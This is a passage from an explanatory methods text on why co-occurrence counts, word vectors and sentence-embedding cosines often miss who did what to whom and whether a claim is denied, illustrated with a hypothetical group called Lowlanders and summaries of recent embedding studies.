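The best reply to the mirror-image proof is that real archives contain more than isolated three-word sentences. A newspaper that often reports attacks by Lowlanders will also report police charging them and judges sentencing them. If it often reports attacks on Lowlanders, words like "hospitalised" and "mourners" will appear near the name instead. Over thousands of articles, the vector for "Lowlanders" could reflect the group's usual role, even though (d) and (e) produce identical counts.

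When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months co-occur, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order, at moderate vector lengths. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency varies with the season. If being an attacker affects the surrounding vocabulary as broadly as the time of year does, a group's usual role should similarly affect its vector.

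*Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. The researchers took the subject, verb and object from real sentences, removed the grammatical clues, shuffled the order and asked people who was doing the action. For "chewed bone dog", the answer is the dog. People chose correctly about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. The researchers then trained a small neural network to do the same task from static vectors, and it was between 82% and 91% accurate on three English collections. Static vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about which nouns tend to act and which tend to be acted on.

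But most of those sentences are easier than (d) and (e). In 954 of the 1,090 English examples, the object was inanimate, as in "guys cooked food". Only 88 had both an animate subject and an animate object, and people found these harder than examples with two inanimate nouns because the roles can often be reversed. For example, "Petrarch meets Laura" is no more likely than "Laura meets Petrarch". Reports of violence between groups also have people in both roles.

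*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) paired each plausible sentence with a version in which the agent and the patient had traded places. A method succeeded if it scored the plausible sentence higher. One method, which used static vectors, averaged the vectors of the patients most associated with the verb and agent, then took the cosine between that average and the vector of the patient in the sentence. It chose correctly in 73% of pairs with a person and an object, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", but in only 62% of pairs with two people, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People scored 100% and 95% respectively, and guessing would give 50%.

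That result concerns ordinary nouns, many of which rarely appear with the verb. A group that features in crime reports every week might have a vector with a much clearer trace, so a test on Lowlanders could score higher than 62%. The more serious problem is that the trace words have the same limit as the verb "attacked". In "Police charged three townspeople with attacking Lowlanders", "charged" is five places from "Lowlanders", well inside a ten-word window, although the Lowlanders are the victims. News reports usually mention both sides, so both names co-occur with words for arrest and words for injury. Anyone who wants to treat "charged" as a sign that Lowlanders appear as offenders would first need to read a sample of the sentences containing both words and count how often Lowlanders are the offenders.

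A static vector pools every use of a word, so it can at best reflect a group's usual role. If Lowlanders are the attackers in 90 reports and the victims in 10, a vector that reflects their usual role will be wrong for those 10.

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) examines cases like these in BERT, a 2018 Google language model. BERT starts with a static vector for each word and revises it layer by layer using the rest of the sentence. The researchers trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the vectors at each layer. They counted a noun's role as atypical when its static vector suggested the other role, so static vectors give the wrong answer in those cases by definition. Classifiers using vectors from the early layers also tended to get these cases wrong, while those using later layers mostly got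 them right.

The researchers also swapped the subject and object in real sentences, producing ones like "The onion chopped the chef". The later layers represented the same word differently depending on whether it was the subject or the object. When the researchers instead scrambled the words locally, moving each at most two places, classifiers did little better than chance on words in atypical roles. The later layers therefore relied on word order, which a symmetric window discards before training begins.

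### Counts that keep some structure

Researchers have changed what counts as a context in order to keep some of this information.

The simplest change is to record position. *Two/Too Simple Adaptations of Word2Vec for Syntax Problems* (Ling, Dyer and colleagues, 2015) gave skip-gram a separate predictor for each place in the window, so that "attacked" just after "Lowlanders" differs from "attacked" just before it. This separates (d) from (e). The new vectors slightly improved the accuracy of a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from 96.68% to 97.05% on a standard collection of parsed English and from 88.73% to 89.79% on tweets. Training was about half as fast.

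However, position is only a proxy for role. In "Lowlanders were attacked by townspeople", the verb follows the name, as it does in (d). If the researcher deletes function words, an ordered window counts these victims as attackers. Keeping them leaves "were" between the name and the verb, which preserves some information about the passive, so it makes sense to keep function words when using ordered windows.

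A second approach uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014), Levy and Goldberg replaced the window with these relations. For "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", the contexts of "scientist" include "discovers, as its subject", and the context of "star" is "discovers, as its object". A two-word window would treat "Australian" as a context of "discovers" and miss "telescope". In (d), "Lowlanders" gets the context "attacked, as its subject", and in (e) it gets "attacked, as its object". Parsers usually give the subject of a passive verb its own label, so a researcher who wants to count all victims together has to merge that label with the object label.

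Parsed contexts also change what a high cosine means. With a five-word window, the nearest neighbours of "Florida" were mostly places within the state, such as Gainesville and Tampa, but with parsed contexts they were mostly other states, such as Texas and Georgia. Levy and Goldberg describe this as a move from similarity of topic to similarity of function. That could help a test of dehumanisation, because "Lowlanders" would lie near "vermin" if writers used both as the object of "exterminate" and the subject of "infest". Nobody in these studies tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. The training data included such roles, but when Levy and Goldberg listed the five contexts most strongly tied to each of six example words, none involved the subject or object of a verb. Most were conjunctions, compound nouns and adjectives.

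Another method skips vectors and attaches the role to the noun before computing PMI, so that "Lowlanders" as subject and "Lowlanders" as object are counted separately. Kauf and colleagues included such a method among their baselines. It added the verb's association with the subject to its association with the object, using a variant of PMI that sets negative values to zero. It picked the plausible sentence in 66% of the pairs with a person and a thing, but did no better than chance when both nouns were animate. A more elaborate model, which used a large graph of which words fill which roles together, reached 90% on the person-and-thing pairs but was also at chance when both nouns were animate. The study's five language models, dating from 2018 to 2023, scored between 74% and 84% on the pairs with two animate nouns.

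Role-tagged counts can still be useful for describing a corpus, even though they score poorly at judging plausibility. If the parser is accurate, they show directly how often Lowlanders are the subject of "attacked" and how often the object, which is the evidence required for the third kind of claim, about roles. But tagging splits each name into two rarer items, and rare words already distort association scores. The counts also still consist of pairs, so they can show that Lowlanders attack and that townspeople are attacked, but not that Lowlanders attacked townspeople. "Lowlanders attacked townspeople" and "Soldiers attacked bandits" together yield the same verb-and-role pairs as "Lowlanders attacked bandits" and "Soldiers attacked townspeople".

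None of these changes recovers denial. The two four-sentence texts about vermin and guests match in word order as well as distance, so an ordered window gives them identical counts. A parser links "vermin" to "Lowlanders" and separately to "not", so the parsed pairs match too. Tagging negation in the same way as roles does work on simple cases. It replaces "vermin" with a new item such as "not_vermin" wherever "not" applies to it, so sentence (b) adds nothing to the count for "Lowlanders" with "vermin". The rule still misses denials that contain no negative word, such as "It is a lie that Lowlanders are vermin".

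## How to score sentences by similarity, and what happens when roles are swapped

Co-occurrence counts and word vectors describe a whole archive. To find particular passages in it, or to score each answer a chatbot gives, a researcher can compare the embedding of each sentence with the embeddings of a few examples of the language being studied. Most current sentence embeddings come from transformers, neural networks that take account of word order, so they can give "Lowlanders attacked townspeople" and "Townspeople attacked Lowlanders" different vectors. In experiments to date, though, the cosine similarity between two such sentences tends to stay high, and is sometimes higher than between a sentence and a true paraphrase of it.

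### Anchors, cosines and thresholds

The researcher first picks an encoder, the program that turns a sentence into a vector. Any language model can produce vectors, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that cosine similarity works as a measure of meaning only if the model's training took it into account.

The researcher then writes the anchors, the example sentences to which all other text will be compared. For vermin language these might be "Lowlanders are vermin" and "Lowlanders infest the city". The test also needs anchors such as "Lowlanders are units to process" if it should catch the mechanistic form. The single word "vermin" is a riskier anchor, because many encoders were trained on pairs of sentences, with few single words. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large encoder, handled single words poorly, while the far smaller all-mpnet-base-v2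 handled them well. Even a space before or after the word changed the results of some encoders, so all texts should be formatted the same way.

The encoder turns the anchors and the sentences under study into vectors, and the researcher takes the cosine between each sentence and each anchor. With several anchors, scoring by the highest cosine picks out sentences that resemble any one of them, while scoring by the average favours sentences that resemble them all a little. Every anchor above names the Lowlanders, so any sentence about Lowlanders will score fairly high. Subtracting the cosine with a neutral anchor, such as "Lowlanders live in the valley", removes part of that effect.

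Finally, the researcher ranks the sentences and reads from the top, or counts those above a threshold. Ranking is enough for finding examples, but a threshold needs more care because a cosine of 0.7 may mean a close paraphrase in one encoder and a loosely related topic in another. The safest way to set the threshold is to have people label a sample of the sentences and choose the cut-off that best reproduces their labels. A write-up should give the encoder's exact version, the anchors, the threshold and the size of the labelled sample.

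### How an encoder builds its vector

The simplest encoder averages static word vectors. A transformer such as BERT adds information about each word's position, then revises the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads set how much each word's vector draws on the others. This produces one vector per word (or piece of a word), and a last step called pooling reduces these vectors to one for the sentence. Some encoders average them, and others keep only the vector of a special marker at the start or end.

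Further training makes the cosines useful. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, describe a common recipe. The program sees a text a, a partner p that belongs with it, and other texts that do not. It adjusts the encoder to reduce

loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

The sum runs over p and all the wrong partners, and τ is a constant, 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose there is one wrong partner and the right partner has a cosine of 0.8. If the wrong partner's cosine is 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 0.2, the loss is about 0.002, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

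The encoder learns only the distinctions it needs to reject the wrong partners. In ordinary training data, most wrong partners are about a different topic, and the data rarely includes a copy of the text with agent and patient swapped. An encoder can therefore do very well on such data while representing little about who did what.

### Why averaged word vectors cannot register a swap

Let L, A and T be the static vectors for "Lowlanders", "attacked" and "townspeople". The averages for sentences (d) and (e) are

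v(d) = (L + A + T) / 3
v(e) = (T + A + L) / 3

The order of addition makes no difference, so these are the same vector, and the cosine of a vector with itself is exactly 1. The same is true for any reordering of any sentence, even if the researcher gives rare words more weight, provided the weight depends only on the word. Better word vectors do not help, because even after training on parsed text, "Lowlanders" has the same vector in every role.

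The passive "Townspeople were attacked by Lowlanders" means the same as (d) but scores lower than the reversed report. Suppose all five of its words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The passive shares three words with (d), so the cosine is 3 / (√3 × √5), or 0.77. A researcher who ranked sentences by their similarity to (d) would find the reversed report at the top and the accurate paraphrase below it. Deleting "were" and "by" raises the paraphrase's score to 1 as well, so the scores can't be used to tell the three sentences apart.

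This proof does not apply to transformers, because a word's vector in a transformer depends on its position and its neighbours. Ralev and colleagues offer an informal theorem that supports a similar conclusion. It assumes that each sentence has a single vector, that cosine is the only score, and that a sentence must lie close to the words and topics it contains. Those requirements push the vector towards a sum of its parts, which ignores order. Some sentences with swapped roles will then lie too close to the original for any fixed margin to separate them from paraphrases. The argument adapts a proof about models that match images with captions. It implies that such pairs exist but does not identify them, so the cosine between (d) and (e) has to be measured in a given transformer.

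### Swapped roles in four language models

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this measurement in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, using 94 base sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Either person could plausibly have saved the other, so only the grammar shows who did. The researchers wrote four variants of each base sentence and compared each variant with its base.

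| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Closeness to the base in all four models | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The author saved the lawyer" | swapped | 1st | low |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | same | 2nd | high |
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | same | 3rd | high |
| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | swapped | 4th | low |

The models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters. The sentence vector was taken from the marker at the start of the sentence for BERT, and from the final full stop for the others. Averaging over all the words gave similar results. Denning and colleagues first rescaled each number in the vectors by its usual mean and spread, so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate the cosine.

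In every model, the swapped sentence was closer to the base sentence than the passive with the same meaning was. The 95% intervals for how often a new set of sentences would show this order were 0.95 to 1 for BERT, 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-2, 0.87 to 0.97 for Persimmon and 0.77 to 0.91 for Llama 2. The swapped sentence was also closer to the base than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the roles and the active voice but changes the words.

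The ratings came from 117 people, who scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100 and were not told to pay attention to grammar. Their ratings showed the opposite pattern, with the passive closer to the base than the swapped sentence was. Ratings for the passive and the version with synonyms did not differ significantly. Although the swapped sentence shared the base's wording, people rated it no closer to the base than the variant that changed the words, the voice and the roles.

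Information about roles might sit in a small part of each vector and have little effect on the overall cosine. To test this, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 harder sentences in 12 grammatical patterns, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a classifier to decide whether the giver was the same in two sentences, using any combination of the numbers in their vectors. They trained it on ten of the patterns and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, against 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, had an average accuracy between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy on individual pairs of patterns ranged from 32% to 99.5%, so what the classifier learned did not transfer reliably.

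The attention heads gave a much clearer result. Denning and colleagues could run this analysis only on BERT, because in the other three models a word cannot draw on words that come after it. The classifier was correct 79% of the time using the weights of a single head, and did about equally well whether the two sentences had similar or very different grammar. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most of the patterns. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with the same giver as more alike than sentences with the roles reversed. BERT therefore does encode who did what, but this has little influence on the vector a researcher would use to score similarity.

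The four models date from 2018 to 2023 and were trained only to predict words. Denning and colleagues chose them to find out what models learn from word prediction alone. The result is a good reason not to take cosines between vectors from a general language model at face value. But it can't settle how sentence encoders behave, because none of the four had the further training on sentence pairs that those encoders get.

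### Swapped roles in sentence encoders

Purpose-built encoders have shown a related weakness. In 2023, Nikolaev and Padó found that the cosine similarity leading sentence encoders gave two sentences depended mainly on whether they mentioned the same participants. Sharing a verb mattered less, and the participants' roles made little difference. Such encoders would therefore rate (d) and (e) as a near-perfect match, and "Lowlanders fed townspeople" would score only slightly lower.

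People's judgements also differ from encoder scores on a broader range of sentences. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) collected human similarity ratings for 2,800 sentence pairs, chosen to vary word combinations systematically. Leading transformers reproduced the ratings poorly. A simple hybrid that combined vectors with an analysis of each sentence's grammatical structure did substantially better, and Fodor and colleagues traced the gain to its sensitivity to specific changes in structure. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so an encoder may still agree well with people on everyday text, where sentences that differ in meaning usually also differ in vocabulary.

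Ralev and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, on four encoders from the MiniLM and GTE families. They first gave each encoder standard training on 100,000 examples from a question-and-answer dataset. Then they measured the cosine between sentences and copies slightly altered by negation, by changing the order or which word belongs with which, or by reversing spatial relations such as left and right. Copies with altered order still had cosines near those of genuine matches. This category includes more than swapped agents and patients, so the result is only indirect evidence about (d) and (e).

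They also tried to fix the weakness by training the encoders on about 24,000 added examples in which the wrong partner was an altered copy. This clearly lowered the cosines for negations and spatial reversals. The average also fell for changes of order, but those scores did not form a separate cluster, so no threshold would have isolated them. The encoders also became worse at their main task, finding relevant passages. A standard measure of search quality fell by 8% to 9% in three of them and by 40% in the fourth, GTE-ModernBERT. Each training run typically took about four minutes, and a longer one might better balance detecting these changes with search quality.

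Some search systems keep a vector for every word instead of pooling them, then average the similarity between each word and its best match in the other sentence. This didn't help in the same experiments, since each word in a reversed sentence still has a match in the original. A small transformer that took the whole grid of word-to-word cosines as input was much better at rejecting the altered copies. It can use the positions of the matches, which are mostly lost when the best matches are averaged.

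### Information can be absent or merely underweighted

A high cosine between (d) and (e) has two possible explanations. The vectors may contain no information about who attacked. Averaged static vectors are identical for the two sentences, so no later analysis can tell them apart. Or the vectors may contain the information while cosine gives it little weight. Suppose each vector has 100 numbers, all either 1 or -1. Of these, 99 reflect the topic, and one is 1 when Lowlanders attack and -1 when they are attacked. The cosine between (d) and (e) is then (99 − 1) / 100, or 0.98, even though anyone who knows which number to read can always identify the attacker.

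Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a more realistic account of how a network might store roles. Each word has a vector, and so does each grammatical slot, such as subject or object. To record that a word fills a slot, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the slot's vector, which gives a table of products. It then adds up the tables for all the words in the sentence.

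This picture gives the cosine between (d) and (e) a simple formula. Assume that the three word vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles, that the slot vectors also have length 1, and that the verb's slot is at right angles to the other two. Let r be the cosine between the subject slot and the object slot. "Attacked" is in the same slot in both sentences and contributes 1 to the dot product. "Lowlanders" and "townspeople" have each changed slots and contribute r. Each sentence vector has length √3, so

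cos(d, e) = (1 + 2r) / 3

| Cosine between the subject and object slots (r) | cos(d, e) | Can a linear formula recover the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.33 | Yes |

When r is 1, the slots are identical and the result is the same as averaging. At any lower value, the attacker can still be fully recovered, however high the cosine. If each word in (d) is replaced with a synonym whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the original and is at right angles to the other words, the paraphrase scores 0.80 whatever the value of r. So when r is 0.9, the reversed sentence scores higher than the paraphrase, which is the order Denning and colleagues found. Zhang and McCoy's fitted version adds a linear transformation, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the cosines of any real encoder.

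Zhang and McCoy also looked for the information in real encoders. They wrote 29,645 sentences of the form "The carpenter will see the magician", using 77 occupations and five verbs, and trained linear classifiers to identify the subject and the object from the sentence vector. On held-out sentences, the classifiers identified the subject correctly at least 99% of the time for ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and a Qwen3 encoder. They identified the object correctly 96% of the time for ModernBERT and more than 99% for the other two. Guessing would be right about once in 77 attempts. But the subject comes first in all these sentences, so the classifiers could have relied on position instead of role. Denning and colleagues used a harder test, with grammar that was unfamiliar to their classifier.

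*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses a language model's internal state to estimate how probable "doctor" and "lawyer" each are as the one who acts, then takes the logarithm of their ratio. A positive value favours the doctor. The values were 8.75 and 8.37 for "The doctor treated the lawyer" and its passive, and -1.00 and -2.38 for the two sentences in which the lawyer treats the doctor. The sign matched who acted in both word orders, so role can be readable apart from position. This is one set of sentences in a text-generating model, and it doesn't show that sentence encoders generally preserve role.

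In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a program reconstructed the exact wording of 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from vectors made by a commercial encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Exact wording includes word order, so the vectors probably preserve some of that order. But the program also uses information about which word orders are likely in English, and the study did not measure how much this contributed. That information would not help with (d) and (e), which are equally good English.

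The right lesson for a test on Lowlanders is in the full title of *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces: the cosine measure need not apply* (2025). If an encoder's vectors contain roles but cosine underweights them, a researcher can label a few hundred sentences by who attacked whom and train a classifier on the vectors. Testing the classifier on grammatical patterns absent from the training set would show whether it had learned roles or only word positions. This would not help with averaged static vectors, because they don't contain roles.

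### A claim that similarity suits: less varied descriptions

Some claims are about resemblance itself, such as the claim that a model describes Lowlanders as all alike while giving townspeople a range of lives and characters. Psychologists have found that people tend to see socially subordinate groups as more homogeneous than dominant ones, and researchers call the equivalent pattern in language models homogeneity bias. To measure it, they collect many texts about each group and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts about the same group. A higher average means less variety. This method doesn't require an anchor or a judgment about whether any single text is degrading.

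Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) introduced this method in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories, with 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in all. Each set of 500 gives 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of texts. Their main analysis used vectors from BERT's second-to-last layer.

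Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations of the cosine scores. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037. All four differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated nearly 13 million pairs as independent observations, even though they came from 52,000 texts that each appear in 499 pairs. The published standard errors are therefore too small. The sizes of the gaps, and whether they recur with other encoders, are better evidence than the significance tests.

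The racial gaps recurred with six alternative set-ups, including three purpose-built sentence encoders. The gender gap was less stable. Among both Asian Americans and White Americans, one of the three sentence encoders scored women's texts as more alike and the other two scored men's texts as more alike, so a study using only one encoder could have reported either result with great confidence.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a shared topic explained the racial gaps. ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, which would make those texts more alike. But the gaps remained both among texts about hardship and among texts about other things, so topic accounts for only part of them. Writers seldom specify that someone is a "White American", and Lee and colleagues think that using this phrase in the prompts would have made the texts about White Americans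 less varied, leading them to underestimate the bias.

*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which Lee also worked on, posed a more serious challenge later the same year. Without using encoders, the researchers had GPT-4 complete prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression, then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen completions would differ. If nine completions in ten are the same and the tenth is always one other word, that chance is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.18. If completions split evenly between two words, it is 0.5. Across five studies, the bias varied greatly with the situation and with small changes to the prompt. The paper suggests that the earlier bias may have come from the encoders rather than the language models.

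The two designs used different encoders, different language models and texts of different lengths. Single words leave far less room for a stereotyped story than 30-word biographies do. The challenge therefore doesn't refute the first result, but it does mean that a finding of this kind needs several prompts, more than one encoder and at least one measure that uses no encoder.

This method also underweights roles. An encoder may treat a story in which a Lowlander rescues a neighbour as a near-duplicate of one in which the neighbour rescues the Lowlander. This matters little if it happens equally often for both groups, but it would distort the comparison if stories about Lowlanders varied mainly in who acts and stories about townspeople varied mainly in subject matter.

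Comparing groups with each other also doesn't show how varied the descriptions ought to be. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared models' answers with people's and found that the models' answers were less diverse for every demographic group and type of question. A model can therefore flatten both townspeople and Lowlanders, and a gap of zero between them would not show that it portrays either group well. High variety can also be a bad sign. At one setting, the model's answers contained more distinct word sequences than people's, but only because they had become incoherent.

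## How to check whether a similarity score follows meaning or wording

A sentence-similarity test for dehumanising language should score a reworded insult as closer to the original than a denial of it, but many encoders do the opposite. "Lowlanders are not vermin" differs from "Lowlanders are vermin" by one word, while "Those valley people are nothing but rats" shares almost no words with it, so a score that follows wording ranks the denial higher. To find out whether a score follows wording or meaning, a researcher has to vary the two separately.

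### What "not" does to an average

Suppose an encoder averages static word vectors that all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between a sentence of nine different words and the same sentence with "not" added is 9 / (√9 × √10), or 0.95. The cosine between the original sentence and a nine-word restatement that keeps three of its words is 3/9, or 0.33. For a sentence of n different words, the cosine with its denial is √(n / (n + 1)). This is 0.87 for "Lowlanders are vermin" and 0.98 for a sentence of 30 words, so a denial changes the score less in longer sentences.

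Real word vectors are not at right angles. Replacement words usually resemble the words they replace, which raises the restatement's score. If each of the six new words has a cosine of 0.5 with the old one, the restatement scores 0.67. It would match the denial's score only if those cosines averaged about 0.92. Unrelated words often have cosines above zero too. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, compared about 80,000 words with one another and found that random pairs scored higher in several large language models than in older encoders. If every pair of different words had a cosine of 0.3, both sentences would look like close matches, but the denial would still score higher, at 0.99 against 0.86 for the restatement.

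Vector lengths also vary, and many researchers give common words less weight, which further shrinks the effect of "not". An average can show that a sentence contains "not" but not what the sentence denies, because it ignores word order. "Lowlanders are guests, not vermin" gets the same vector as "Lowlanders are vermin, not guests".

In a transformer, "not" can change the vectors of the words around it, but often only slightly. Mahajan and colleagues measured the angle between whole-sentence vectors in seven models, where a smaller angle means a higher cosine. In six of the seven, negated copies were on average closer to the original than paraphrases were. For LLaMA 3, the angle was 22 degrees for negated copies and 27 for paraphrases, or cosines of about 0.93 and 0.89. Only in SimCSE, a sentence encoder from 2021, were the paraphrases closer, by less than one degree. *Text Corpora as Concept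 Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Adding "very well" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the two sentences produced a cosine of 0.98.

### Negation in current encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the encoder scored the original sentence as more similar to its partner or to its negated version. People rated the pair "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1. The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the partner 0.82 and the negated version 0.94. None of the nine encoders in this example scored the partner higher.

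When people rated the two sentences as nearly unrelated, the denial was closer than the partner in 99% of cases. That is defensible, since a denial at least shares the topic. For ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, the denial was closer about half the time. For ratings above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. But restatements in this dataset can keep much of the original wording, as the polar bear example does, so 77% may be too high an estimate for insults reworded entirely.

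Cao's repair changes the cosine and leaves the encoder alone. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors. For each training example, Cao took the term for the sentence and its restatement and subtracted the term for the sentence and its denial. The average of these differences, v, shows how much a position helps to tell restatements from denials. Position k then gets the weight

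w(k) = e^(a × v(k)) / Σ e^(a × v(j))

where the sum runs over all positions j and the constant a controls how strongly the weights favour the helpful ones. The researcher multiplies each vector by these weights before taking the cosine. The figures below are averages over the eight encoders.

| Test | Guessing | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement or simple denial | 50% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
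| Denials mixed with antonyms, weights learned from simple denials | 33.3% | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| Denials mixed with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples of the same kind | 33.3% | 59.2% | 73.7% |

The weights cannot add information to a vector, so the encoders' vectors must already have contained some information about negation that the ordinary cosine underused. Using the weights lowered the correlation with people's similarity ratings only slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86. But weights learned from simple denials helped little with harder ones, so anyone using this method on newspaper text would need training examples that resemble the denials in that text.

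NevIR is a stricter test. Each item has two almost identical passages that differ in a negation, and two questions, one for each passage. A method passes an item only if it picks the right passage for both questions, so guessing gives 25%. A method that ignores negations tends to pick the same passage twice, which gets one question right but fails the item. A score far below 25% is therefore a sign that the method is insensitive to negations, and doesn't mean that it reverses their meaning.

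van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found that encoders with a single vector per text scored between 6.5% and 39.0%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. The best result, 77.3%, came from a language model, o3-mini, that read the question and both passages together. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, found a similar gap with newer models. They combined an encoder from the Qwen3 series with two methods that match individual words, and the combined score was right on 10.8% of pairs. This rose to 59.0% when a language model, Qwen3-14B, graded the 20 top-ranked passages by reading each one with the question. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from comparing two texts only after reducing each to one vector.

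Further training can make an encoder better at distinguishing a sentence from its negation. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained an encoder called MPNet to place the hedged versions close to the originals and the negated ones further away. Its NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. Before the training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the two figures were 0.39 and 0.85. The average score over 56 general tests fell by less than two points, but the score for finding relevant passages fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Such training may teach something narrower than negation. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained an encoder on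 NevIR, it did not improve on a second test, which used questions such as which flowers "besides tulips" grow in the Netherlands.

Encoders that match text with other media show the same weakness. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, used CLIP to rank photographs for "no X", where X was an object such as an umbrella. The ranking was almost the same as for "a X", and a photograph without the object outscored one with it only about 12% of the time. The negated text vectors did contain a usable signal, however. Amplifying the part of the vector that the object's own vector could not account for raised the figure towards 66%. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, report nearly identical vectors for affirmed and negated captions in models that match text with sound, and they attribute more of the failure to the vectors themselves.

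### How wording gets mistaken for meaning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers who take a cosine and rename it as a social concept, such as bias or novelty, without checking what else affects it. They split a text's vector into a part c for the concept and a part z for everything else, such as topic and style. For two texts, the cosine is then

cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

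Suppose a sentence's vector has a part c, of length 1, that records whether the sentence affirms or denies that Lowlanders are vermin, and a part z, of length 3, that records its wording. Compared with the original sentence, a denial with otherwise identical wording has the opposite c and the same z, so it scores (−1 + 9) / 10, or 0.80. A restatement has the same c, and if the cosine between the two z parts is 0.5, it scores (1 + 4.5) / 10, or 0.55. The denial scores higher than the restatement even though the vectors record which sentence affirms the claim and which denies it. The same can happen with swapped roles.

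Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose such measures. Eleven made a partial attempt to show that the score did not simply reflect something like topic or style, six made no attempt, and none of the 17 fully showed it.

When testing negation, the main thing to rule out is lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured it as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. In naturally written sentences, reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. Frias argues that this is because people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In a test built from natural reversals and restatements, the reversals are therefore closer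 to the original in wording but further from it in meaning.

Frias showed how badly this can mislead by comparing opposite-meaning sentences worded much like the original with same-meaning sentences worded very differently, on two tasks and with nine encoder configurations. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence with the same meaning as the original scores above a randomly chosen one with the opposite meaning, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and never exceeded 0.04. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that the encoders systematically score sentences with opposite meanings as more similar than sentences with the same meaning.

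Frias made the same mistake during the study. In an early comparison, restating a sentence moved its vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it did in all 180 cases, which seemed to show that reversals always move the vector less. But when the reversal and the restatement were equally close to the original in wording, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Encoders can also miss changes in meaning other than negation when the wording stays similar. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave encoders a sentence, a paraphrase and a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. An encoder succeeded if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third. Two recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, were almost perfect when the third sentence named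 a different person or thing. They struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as moving a parked motorcycle from inside a building to outside it. This suggests that, in a test on Lowlanders, an encoder may reliably detect that a sentence is about another group but miss a change in what is said about Lowlanders.

### The two-by-two test

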